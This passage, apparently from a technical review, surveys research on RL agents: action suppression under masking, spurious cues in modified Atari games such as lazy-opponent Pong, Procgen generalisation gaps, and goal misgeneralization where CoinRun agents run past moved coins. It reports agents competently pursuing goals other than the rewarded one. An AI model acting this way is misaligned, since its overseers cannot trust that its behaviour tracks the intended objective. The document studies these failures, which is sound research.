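The $n$ in the bound comes from the other actions. At each state, the changes to all $n$ logits add up to zero, so when one logit falls, the others rise on average. The sum in the softmax denominator therefore can't fall below its starting value. With four actions and $K = 5$, the probability of the needed action is at most 0.0017, down from 0.25. An agent on the staircase would then need about 600 attempts, on average, to descend once.

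The bound falls exponentially with $K$, but $K$ need not grow at a steady rate. Each update's contribution to $K$ includes $\pi(a \mid s)$, the action's current probability in the visited states, so plain gradient ascent adds less and less to $K$ as the action becomes rare there. The bound therefore need not fall exponentially with the number of updates, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay that way.

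Zabounidis and colleagues prove the result only for fixed features, where training changes the last layer but not $h$. In a deep network, training changes both, and they do not analyse that case. They did measure the correlation between deep networks' last-layer activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not, and found values of about 0.4 to 0.8 during training. The second condition uses a slightly different quantity, a dot product with a weighted average, but the correlations still show that the networks used overlapping features for the two kinds of state, as the mechanism requires.

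In the version of their paper for an August 2026 conference, Zabounidis and colleagues describe an entropy bonus as reactive rather than preventive. The bonus produces no direct update in states the agent has not visited, and it opposes suppression only after the agent has reached the state and the action has become rare. Their March 2026 preprint had instead derived a minimum probability that the bonus would guarantee.

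### Staircases and doors

To look for suppression in practice, Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and 43 actions, of which only five to eight are valid in a typical state. "Descend" works only if the agent is standing on a downward ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Otherwise, it wastes a step but carries no penalty.

At the start of training, "descend" had a probability of 1 in 43, or about 0.023. In agents trained without a mask, its probability in states where it was valid fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. MiniHack Corridor-5 has five rooms connected by corridors, and the agent must open doors to reach a staircase. There, the probability of "open door" beside a closed door also fell without a mask, from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask that allowed these actions only in states where they were valid,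 their probabilities in those states stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

The suppression was temporary and mostly delayed these agents' learning. In Craftax, the probability of "descend" stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames and began to recover once the agents had visited enough staircases. After a billion frames, the best unmasked network scored 43.9, slightly less than the 45.6 of the same network trained with a mask. In MiniHack, agents trained with and without a mask both ended with returns close to the maximum of 1.

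Suppression eventually slows down, and recovery is slow, because the average change to an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability. Once that probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0017, an equally large advantage raises the logit about 150 times more slowly than at the start. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general weakness of softmax policies. Once a policy has concentrated its probability on inferior actions, standard methods need many updates to undo this. The problem can also arise when the environment suddenly changes after training has converged, for example when someone repairs a lever late in training. The paper proposes an estimator that uses noise in the rewards and errors in the value estimates to escape sooner, but this doesn't help a frozen policy, because its parameters no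 longer change.

### Predicting which actions are valid

A mask prevents suppression, but it puts little pressure on the network to learn when an action is valid. In agents trained with a mask, Zabounidis and colleagues found that features in valid and invalid states remained correlated at about 0.8 or more. The network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was useless. It had learned to descend at staircases, but its features barely distinguished staircases from other places, so without the mask it would have tried to descend nearly everywhere.

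To fix this, they add a small output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid in the current state, and train these outputs on correct answers from hand-written rules of the game. Since the new outputs share the earlier layers with the policy, those layers have to learn features that distinguish a staircase from bare floor. The training gives more weight to mistakes that would change the policy's behaviour more. At test time, the predictions can replace the true mask.

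The table gives the returns of their highest-scoring kind of network, which has a memory of past observations.

| Training | Craftax, true mask | Craftax, predicted mask | MiniHack, true mask | MiniHack, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 43.9 | 43.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With a mask | 45.6 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| With a mask and validity prediction | 48.8 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Across all the network types tested, the scores of agents trained only with a mask fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3 in MiniHack when the mask was removed. In Craftax they fell to −0.9, the score for losing nine health points and achieving nothing.

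It is not entirely clear what, if anything, replaced the mask in these agents. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the test as removing the mask, but in an appendix they attribute the collapse in Craftax to the lack of a trained validity predictor. If the agents used an arbitrary mask from an untrained predictor, it may also have blocked actions they needed. The collapse would then overstate the harm of removing the mask alone.

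Validity prediction restored most of the performance in Craftax, but it did only about as well as training without any mask. The method also depends on the validity labels available in training. If the lever in the training room was connected to nothing, the rules would label pulling it as invalid, and an accurate predictor would learn that label. If someone later connected the lever to the gate, the predicted mask could still block the pull.

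### Two histories behind the same behaviour

Suppose an agent with frozen weights pulls a working lever on only 2 visits in 1,000. If a mask blocked the pull throughout training, the pull's logit might still be near 0, and pulls might be rare only because training raised the logit for walking to about 6. If the agent could pull the lever during training but pulling it was useless, training may have pushed the pull's logit far down. Recordings of the agent would look alike in both cases.

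Repeating training from different random starting weights could help separate these cases. The logit of a blocked action should vary from run to run because training never adjusts it directly, while the logit of a useless action should end up low almost every time. Copies of the network saved during training would also show whether the pull's own logit fell or the others rose.

Neither history requires the agent to have a preference about what lies behind the gate. Under the mask, the reward for pulling never reaches the pull's logit. In the suppressed case, $K$ depends only on what happened in states the agent visited, so before the first useful pull, a gate to a reward of 1,000 would produce the same suppression as a gate to a reward of 1. The frozen policy may therefore seem indifferent to the reward, since it pulls equally rarely however large the reward is, but further training can change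 this behaviour. The Craftax agents that had almost stopped descending were doing so again some 100 million frames later, after enough visits to staircases, with the same network and the same rewards. Their early behaviour did not reflect a settled disposition to stay on the first floor.

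## Modified Atari games: which cues the policy relies on

A policy can have a working output for every action and still choose among them based on the wrong cue. In Pong, an Atari version of table tennis, two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball. The agent should follow the ball, but the computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, so an agent that matches the opponent's height also ends up in about the right place. The opponent's paddle can therefore become a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right action in training but doesn't determine it. The agent's scores would not reveal the problem, because the cue works as long as the opponent keeps tracking the ball.

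An experimenter has to change the game to expose such a cue. Some Atari cartridges include alternative game modes, which Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used in 2018 to show that agents trained on one version of a game overfit to it. However, these modes are limited to what the original designers included, and none was meant to separate a paddle's effect on the policy from a ball's.

### Overwriting the game's memory

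*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make more targeted changes. The games' source code isn't openly available, but a running game keeps the positions, colours and speeds of its objects in numbered memory cells, which a program can read and overwrite. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in a column.

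Pong takes more care. Two cells, 21 and 50, hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 50 has no effect, because the game ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. Overwriting cell 21 does move the paddle. HackAtari uses this to create a version called Lazy Enemy:

- At each step it compares the ball's current position with the previous one to find out which way the ball is travelling.
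- While the ball is heading for the agent, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the place where it last hit the ball.
- Once the agent has returned the ball, the opponent can move again.

The opponent therefore stands still while the agent has to get its paddle into position. The ball moves as before, and every object looks the same. The opponent should also be easier to beat, since it starts moving late.

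### Why the reward does not favour the ball

A simple model shows why training might leave the agent dependent on the opponent. Let $b$ be the height of the ball and $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle, and suppose the agent moves its own paddle to the height

$$t = \alpha b + \beta e, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The agent then misses the ball's height by

$$t - b = \beta(e - b)$$

In training, the opponent's height $e$ is close to the ball's height $b$, so the error is close to zero whatever weight $\beta$ the agent gives the opponent. An agent that uses only the ball ($\beta = 0$) and an agent that uses only the opponent ($\beta = 1$) earn nearly the same reward. If the opponent instead stands still 20 units below the ball, and the agent's paddle can reach a ball up to 4 units from its centre, the agent catches the ball only when $\beta$ is at most 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$ it aims 10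 units too low and misses, although half of its aim still comes from the ball. A real network does not compute a weighted sum of two heights, but many different rules still fit its training games about equally well.

Work on spurious cues outside Atari has a way to measure this. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) splits each input into causal features and a spurious attribute, and sorts the cases into groups by the right answer and the attribute. It then compares the error rate in the worst group, $R_{\max}$, with the average error rate:

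$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}$$

In Pong, the correct action might be "up" or "down", and the attribute might be whether the opponent is above or below the agent. If the two agree in 99% of training cases, an agent that errs in 1% of those cases and 80% of the others has an average error rate of only 1.8%, but an error rate of at least 80% in its worst group. The average training score barely reflects the agent's dependence on the opponent's position because the action and the attribute so rarely disagree.

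*Spurious Tool Use* examines a language-model agent trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. In training, factual questions came with a particular pair of formatting tags and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required running code. When the experimenters added the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. It had both tools throughout and could use both, so the tags affected only which one it chose.

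### What happened when the paddle stopped

In the 2024 tests, agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, won by an average of 16 points in games played to 21. Against the lazy opponent, the same agents lost by 12.6, or roughly 21 to 8. An earlier paper from the same research group first reported the dependence on the opponent, and also found that agents failed when the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle.

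The affected agents still won several more points per game than an agent that played at random, which lost by 20.1 points. This fits the model above, since the ball sometimes arrives near the height where the opponent stopped. Delfosse and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the agents as incapable of catching the ball.

PPO agents that trained against the lazy opponent from the start won by an average of 18.1 points, so the algorithm and network can learn to rely on the ball when the opponent's position no longer helps. The first agents failed because of what they had learned in ordinary Pong, rather than because the network could not see the ball.

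Measuring what agents look at does not settle how they use it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked ten agents on each of three custom versions of Pong. During training, the agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally, at about the time their scores improved, to their own paddle. Attending to the ball before the opponent does not rule out copying the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues found that importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, also marked the ball in agents that lost to the lazy opponent. Such a map can show that the ball matters without showing how much the agent's aim depends on it.

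*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Pong demonstrator that constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. Good play doesn't require seeing the opponent's paddle, because the opponent follows a fixed policy and the ball and the agent's own paddle contain enough information to choose a move. When the experimenters masked the unnecessary areas, their method, Causal-DQN, learned to track the ball. It also outperformed versions without the causal correction in modified forms of all 12 Atari games tested.

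### Nine changes to eight games

HackAtari's first release contained 50 variations on 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues reported PPO scores for nine of them, averaged over three training runs of 10 million frames each. For each game, at least three people practised the original and then played both versions. In the table, "changed game" means the variation named in the first column.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | Humans, original | Humans, changed game | Random, changed game |
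|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59 |
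| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

The PPO agents lost points on every change, while the humans gained on all except Boxing. Some human gains were small compared with the differences between players. In Space Invaders, the average rose by 86 points with a standard deviation of 616. The human advantage on the changed games also varied a lot. In Pong, the humans did no better than the "broken" agents against the lazy opponent, and in Boxing they did worse than random play.

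The scores of zero in Donkey Kong and Kangaroo have a different explanation from the losses in Pong. In both games, the player must climb to the top of a structure full of hazards. Removing the hazards makes the climb safe, and the human players reached the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the PPO agents had never learned to do this because they had never observed a reward for it. The agents had presumably collected their points from the hazards themselves, since Donkey Kong awards points for jumping over barrels and Kangaroo for punching monkeys. Agents trained on the safe versions from the start also scored 0, because random exploration never reached the first reward, so the zeros can be explained without a spurious cue.

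The training game had ladders and the agents had the actions to climb them, but climbing to the top had never earned them a reward, which made it an unreinforced affordance. Rewarding the same actions differently can change the behaviour. In Kangaroo, giving less reward for punching and more for reaching the joey (the young kangaroo at the top) yields a policy closer to the game's apparent purpose. HackAtari also has a version of Kangaroo that starts the agent on a random floor, which makes it easier to reach the joey by chance during training.

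### Two hundred million frames and a larger human study

Ten million frames is a short training run for Atari, and a handful of human players is a small sample. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore trained several kinds of agent for 200 million frames on 17 games and compared them with human players on 15. They focused on simplifications, changes that should make a game easier.

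The study gives the number of variations as both 30 and 32, and its list contains 32. It also gives the number of human participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the experiment and the researchers kept data from 128 of them, so 128 is the better-supported figure.

Much longer training did not remove the problem. Even IMPALA, a method that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Human players improved on most of them. IMPALA nevertheless stayed above human level on average across the modified games, which sounds contradictory until one considers how researchers compare scores from different games. The usual human-normalised score is

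$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

so that random play scores 0 and human play scores 1. An agent that scores 5 on the original game and loses 60% of that still scores 2, twice the human level. A few games in which an agent far exceeds human players can also raise its average enough to make up for poor results elsewhere. The drop tells us how much an agent depended on the details of its training game, while the remaining score tells us how well it can still play. An agent can lose a great deal and still beat a person.

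The Pong results also differed between agents. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6 against the lazy opponent, whereas the other agents that learned from pixels fell to between −13 and −18. All of them trained on the same game with the same reward, so deep reinforcement learning on ordinary Pong does not always make an agent depend on the opponent's paddle. The rule an agent learns seems to depend on its training method or its network, but Delfosse and colleagues' scores do not show which of these explains IMPALA's smaller drop.

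### Replacing the pixels with a list of objects

If the trouble came mainly from working with raw pixels, giving the agent a cleaner description of the scene should help. An object-centred agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as their positions, instead of raw pixels. In Pong, the list would contain the ball and the two paddles. A companion program called OCAtari reads these properties from the game's memory.

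In the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues found that colour changes barely affected object-centred agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. The colour result is unsurprising because painting a car black need not change the position listed for it. Since these agents did not have to recognise objects in an image and still failed when the objects behaved differently, poor recognition of unfamiliar pixels cannot account for all of the failures.

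The object list does not remove spurious cues either. It separates the ball from the opponent's paddle, but the heights of both still predict where the agent should go. In the model above, the agent receives $b$ and $e$ as two clean numbers, but training still doesn't determine $\beta$. Deleting the opponent from the list would force $\beta$ to zero, but whoever deletes it must already know which object is misleading. In other games, the opponent's position may be essential.

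An object list can also contain an unfamiliar combination of numbers even when each number is within its usual range. During training, the ball seldom approached while the opponent was far from the ball's height, but this happens constantly in the lazy version.

### Does a lower score reveal a misaligned policy?

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong agents "misaligned" and group them with the CoinRun agents that run to the end of a level instead of to the coin. They treat both as cases of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a changed environment competently pursues something other than what training rewarded. A low score against a lazy opponent is not enough to show this, because two agents with different goals would both lose. One might still be trying to return the ball, in the sense that its behaviour is organised around doing so, but estimate the ball's position from a bad cue.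 The other might have learned to stay level with the opponent, and do that well even when the ball goes elsewhere.

The simplest alternative explanation for a drop in an agent's score is that the modified game is harder. Delfosse and colleagues argue against this using simplified games and a human study. Earlier robustness tests mostly made tasks more complex, and people also struggle to maintain their performance on those. People generally improve on simplified games, so difficulty cannot explain why agents get worse on them. This argument is convincing for most of the games, but weaker for changes such as the one-armed Boxing of the 2024 tests, where humans also lost points, or a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, which is different but not obviously easier.

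The human comparison does not, however, rule out that an agent fails because its input is unfamiliar. A network may respond badly to a frame unlike those in training even if it never relied on the feature the experimenter changed. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, rebuilt Atari games from scratch with closely matching graphics and rules. Agents trained in the rebuilt games learn at similar rates and find some of the same tricks. Yet according to the paper, small implementation details or a different random number generator are enough to stop a policy trained in one simulator from transferring directly to another. The paper gives this as a reason for its design, not as the result of a controlled experiment. Still, if a policy can fail in a close copy of its game, a drop in performance after a deliberate change is weak evidence about which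 cue the policy was using.

In Freeway, the two explanations are hard to separate. Each lane normally has its own car colour and speed, so an agent could learn to judge speed from colour. Turning all the cars black would remove that cue, but black cars might also look strange to an agent that never used colour this way. Either could explain the fall from 31.4 to 24.6. An experimenter could swap the colours between lanes, keeping every colour familiar but pairing it with the wrong speed. If the agent then timed its steps to the speeds those colours used to indicate, unfamiliar colours alone would be a poor explanation.

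In Pong, likewise, the direction of the agent's errors would be more informative than its score. If the agent follows the opponent, it should miss towards the opponent's height, with an error proportional to $e - b$. Moving the frozen opponent up by 10 units should then move the agent's paddle up by $10\beta$. We would have no particular reason to expect this pattern if the odd scene only disrupted the policy in a general way. IMPALA lost little performance in the same odd scenes as the other agents, which is also weak evidence against a purely general disruption, although IMPALA may just be less sensitive to unusual input.

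People also start with advantages that the agents lack. Someone who has never played Pong still knows that a ball keeps moving when nobody touches it and that paddles are for hitting balls. A sample page from the 2025 human study also describes the modification to the player. Most people would find it useful to know, for example, that their opponent will stand still, but the frozen agents received no such description.

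Human players can bring general knowledge to a changed game or use a sentence of instructions. These abilities are arguably part of the human intelligence that agents lack, according to the 2025 study's title, so comparing agents with human players supports that broad claim well. The comparison gives weaker support to the narrower claim that a particular agent failed because it had learned a shortcut in training. To test that claim, an experimenter needs a control scene that is equally unusual but leaves the suspected cue intact.

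### Changes that take away and changes that add

Most HackAtari changes remove or alter something in the game, such as removing barrels, stopping ice from drifting or making an opponent stand still. These changes are well suited to finding out what a policy depended on, because its score drops when it loses something it needed. They provide much less evidence about whether a policy would take up a new opportunity.

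A few of the variations that Delfosse and colleagues list in 2025 add an option. One lets the player steer a missile, and another lets the player return to a city already visited. Others make ghosts edible or start the player with a full inventory. The study gives no scores for these variations, so it doesn't show whether agents ignore, mishandle or use the additions. Even with scores, some results would be hard to interpret, because an agent might run into an edible ghost by accident, and a full inventory may open doors that the agent was going to walk through anyway.

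Some removals do open an easier way to the reward, and these are closer to the case of the unused lever. On the project page for the 2025 study, Delfosse and Blüml give crossing a road without driving cars as an example of a simple task at which agents fail. HackAtari's stopped-car version of Freeway leaves the cars visible but motionless, so that any agent can cross safely. A frozen policy may fail here because it has learned to wait whenever a car is in a certain position ahead. In the ordinary game, the car drives on, the picture changes and the agent goes. If the car never moves, the picture stays the same. A policy that sees only the last four frames has no record of how long it has waited, so it gives the same probabilities at every step. If the probability of stepping forward is 0.01, the agent waits 100 decisions on average before it tries, and if it always takes its most probable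 action, it waits until the game ends.

*JAXtari* makes additions easier to build, since researchers can edit the rules of its rebuilt games directly. HackAtari can change only what the original game stores in its working memory, so it cannot, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo. JAXtari can move them, change how objects look, punish the agent for punching or turn a bonus into a penalty. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games in JAXtari and tested them on a wider range of changes than before. Scores again fell overall, and improvements were rare.

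A drop in score means something different when the reward has changed. If a bonus looks the same as before but now subtracts points, the agent can't see the change, so collecting the bonus is an unavoidable error, like pressing the unlabelled button in the wrong world. Moving a ladder is a fairer test of whether the policy can use a route, because the agent can see the new position. If it still walks to where the ladder used to be, it has learned a location, but if it heads for the ladder in its new place, it has at least learned to use the ladder itself as a cue.

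## Procgen: new levels, moved coins and surplus keys

A program builds Procgen's levels, which makes it harder for an agent to rely on fixed locations. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the suite with 16 games, including mazes, shooters and platform games (in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles). The program varies each level's layout and background, the look of the objects, and where and when they appear. In every game, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among the same 15 actions.

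For the standard test, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels of each game's easy version and 500 of its hard version. The main result is usually the generalisation gap, which is the difference in performance between these levels and held-out levels from the same generator.

The held-out levels use the same actions and kinds of object as the training levels. In Heist, for example, the agent walks through a maze, collects coloured keys and opens locks of the same colours to reach a gem. A held-out level has the same keys, locks and gem in a different maze. The gap between a policy's training and held-out scores is therefore not direct evidence of how it would treat a kind of object it had never seen.

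Procgen's shared set of 15 actions includes some that do nothing in a given game. Those actions still do nothing in the standard test, so it can't show whether a policy would use one that started to work.

### More levels and larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. In almost every game, agents trained on a small set did much better on those levels than on held-out ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which experience on some levels helps the agent with others.

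Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in one fixed order. These agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then presented levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. In eight of the games, they also trained agents on only a single difficult level. The average return was still 0 after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward. Varied levels can therefore help an agent discover what an object is for, as well as use it in new surroundings.

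In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues compared a small network design from early Atari research with a larger design at three widths. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. Larger networks learned faster and scored higher on held-out levels, although some games benefited more than others, and the small design almost completely failed to train. The experiments tested new layouts, so they don't show whether size also helps with new kinds of object.

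### Reading a score against random play

A generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured that score on the same levels as the trained policies. The study covers the easy versions of eight games, with six training runs per game, 200 training levels and 100 held-out levels.

Keshari also compared sampling actions from a policy's probabilities with always taking the most probable action. The table gives held-out returns for the same trained weights under both rules, and the gap under sampling.

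| Game | Random floor | Sampled action | Most probable action | Gap with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

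Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but their policies perform very differently on held-out levels. In Miner, where the agent digs through dirt to collect diamonds, the sampled policy scores 5.1 times the random floor, while in Heist it does no better than chance. CoinRun has practically no gap, but the policy's score of 5.72 out of 10 is not much above the 5 that Cobbe and colleagues give for a policy trained without seeing the screen.

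The rule for choosing actions matters just as much. When the Miner policies always took their most probable action, they scored below the random floor in all six runs. An experimenter who tested only that rule might conclude that the agent could not play, or even that it had not learned to pursue diamonds, although the same weights collect many diamonds when actions are sampled. Neither rule is better in every game, since FruitBot agents did better with the most probable action.

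Keshari considers two explanations for the poor results in Miner. The agent may repeat a bad choice until time runs out, as a Freeway agent might in front of a stopped car, whereas sampling would eventually produce a different move. Or the policy may split its preference between several buttons that do the same thing. For example, if the policy gives three "left" buttons a probability of 0.2 each and one "up" button 0.25, an agent that always presses the most probable button will go up, even though the total probability of going left is 0.6.

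Keshari tested the idea of split preferences by adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing the most probable movement, but the scores stayed at 0.47 on Miner and 0.08 on Heist. Repetition is therefore the more likely explanation, although the test does not establish it, because Keshari's grouping missed buttons that are equivalent only in certain situations.

Equivalent buttons also make a policy look more random than it is. Keshari copied the game at 400 moments of random play, tried all 15 actions from each, and compared the results. The games had only 4 to 11 distinct actions, and between 32% and 66% of the policies' entropy came from randomness among actions with identical effects. In Miner, the entropy was about 2.1, out of a maximum of 2.7 for 15 equally likely actions, but it fell to 0.7 after Keshari merged the equivalent actions in each state. Anyone counting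 how often an agent uses a particular action should therefore group the duplicates first. Duplicates can also mislead tests of new affordances. If a button had the same effect as standing still during training, training did not favor standing still over pressing it, so an agent might press the button often after it gained a use without responding to that use.

With 25 million steps and more copies of the game running in parallel, the agents' training return in Heist rose to 6.94, which means that they completed about 69% of the levels they had practised on. On held-out levels they scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents could often get through the locks in familiar mazes, so if one of them left a key lying in a new maze, we could not infer that it had no use for keys.

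Most of Keshari's agents were weak. The main runs lasted 8 million steps, less than a third of the 25 million that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for the easy games. The agents in these runs averaged 0.19 on held-out levels, on a scale where 0 is the score of the policy trained without seeing the screen and 1 is the best or nearly the best possible score. Better-trained agents may depend less on the rule for choosing actions, since the rule matters little when one action is much more probable than the others. The study also has a single author and covers only half of the suite. Still, the problem with taking the most probable action likely affects few published results. Keshari checked twelve Procgen codebases, and the eleven that test on held-out levels all sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents.

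### A coin in an unusual place

Even an agent that scores perfectly on held-out levels may have learned the wrong rule. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and pits, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which in the standard game is always at the right end. "Go to the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward in every standard level, so scores on those levels cannot reveal which rule the agent learned.

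In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this behaviour, because an agent running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a script that moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5%. They attribute most or all of the difference to the trained agent's ability to avoid hazards and not get stuck. They also describe an agent that repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

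A better comparison is with an equally skilled agent that cannot see the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with an invisible coin but still rewarded the agent for touching it. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as with a visible coin. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline and found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The coin may therefore have influenced those agents somewhat, but they collected many of the coins by accident.

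The coin had always been beside the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall by making it permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The critic, the part of the network that estimates the return from each state, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic therefore relied on different features of the level, even though they were trained together and shared image-processing layers.

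Every reward in training came from touching the coin. But the actions that led to the reward were mostly running and jumping to the right, and nothing in the training levels made those actions depend on seeing the coin. So even an object that has always brought reward may have little effect on what a policy does.

The reason the coin had so little effect is less clear. The network may detect the coin without using it to choose actions, or it may hardly detect it because the end wall already provided all the information it needed. The critic's estimates fit the second possibility. Langosco and colleagues also mapped the pixels that most affected the critic. These maps sometimes highlighted the coin, but the team found them hard to interpret. An agent's passing the coin therefore doesn't show that it could have pursued the coin and was indifferent to it.

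### Retained skill and a changed goal

CoinRun agents that reach the end of a level have clearly kept some of their abilities. Langosco and colleagues use this evidence to distinguish goal misgeneralization, which requires competent behaviour, from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts almost at random.

They make the distinction precise by asking whether a goal explains the agent's path better than a simple rule does. For a trajectory $\tau$, they define

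$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible reward functions and $d$ over "devices", which are policies that don't optimise anything. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

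Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a 20×20 grid world. They compared a goal-directed explanation of each path with a device explanation, using the negative logarithm of the path's probability, where a lower number means a better explanation. For a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the numbers were 14.1 for the goal-directed explanation and 30 for the device explanation, so the method classified it as goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, they were 72 and 69, so the method classified it as a device. The paths came from scripts, not trained networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so in CoinRun they based the diagnosis on watching agents get through difficult levels.

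Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test environment, which they provisionally take to mean that it could learn the task there quickly compared with learning it from scratch. Under this definition, an agent that ignores the coin and reaches the end of every level has a capability failure if it would need long retraining to find the coin. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit goal or anything like a desire.

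Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence that an agent with the usual CoinRun skills can quickly learn to pursue moved coins. After training in ordinary levels, their agent used images of the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, and a person picked the right one. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the original training, and got the coin in 71.7% of levels. However, the method is proprietary to the company behind the paper, so the result is hard for others to check.

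### Moving the coin during training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much less likely to miss it at test time. Higher percentages reduced misses further.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move. When they trained agents with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level, the agents also collected coins anywhere else in the level. Their results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so the original failure was not limited to Langosco and colleagues' PPO agents.

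The agents in this replication had almost 100 million levels available in training, far more than the 10,000 that could close the usual Procgen gap between training and test performance. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and the agents still ran past it when it was placed elsewhere. The number of levels matters less here than whether any of them put the coin somewhere other than the end.

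Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner, and these agents went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region around the corner during training. The agents continued to use location as a guide until that region was quite large. (In another maze, agents had to choose between two unfamiliar objects that each resembled the old target, which is a question about preferences and not about location.)

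Training with moved coins may have taught the network to detect coins, to use a detection it already had, or both, so the success of this fix doesn't show what the original frozen policy could see or do. The result does help predict what later versions of an agent will do. For example, a small change in the training levels could end a CoinRun agent's behaviour of leaving coins alone, even if someone was relying on it.

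### Twice as many keys as chests

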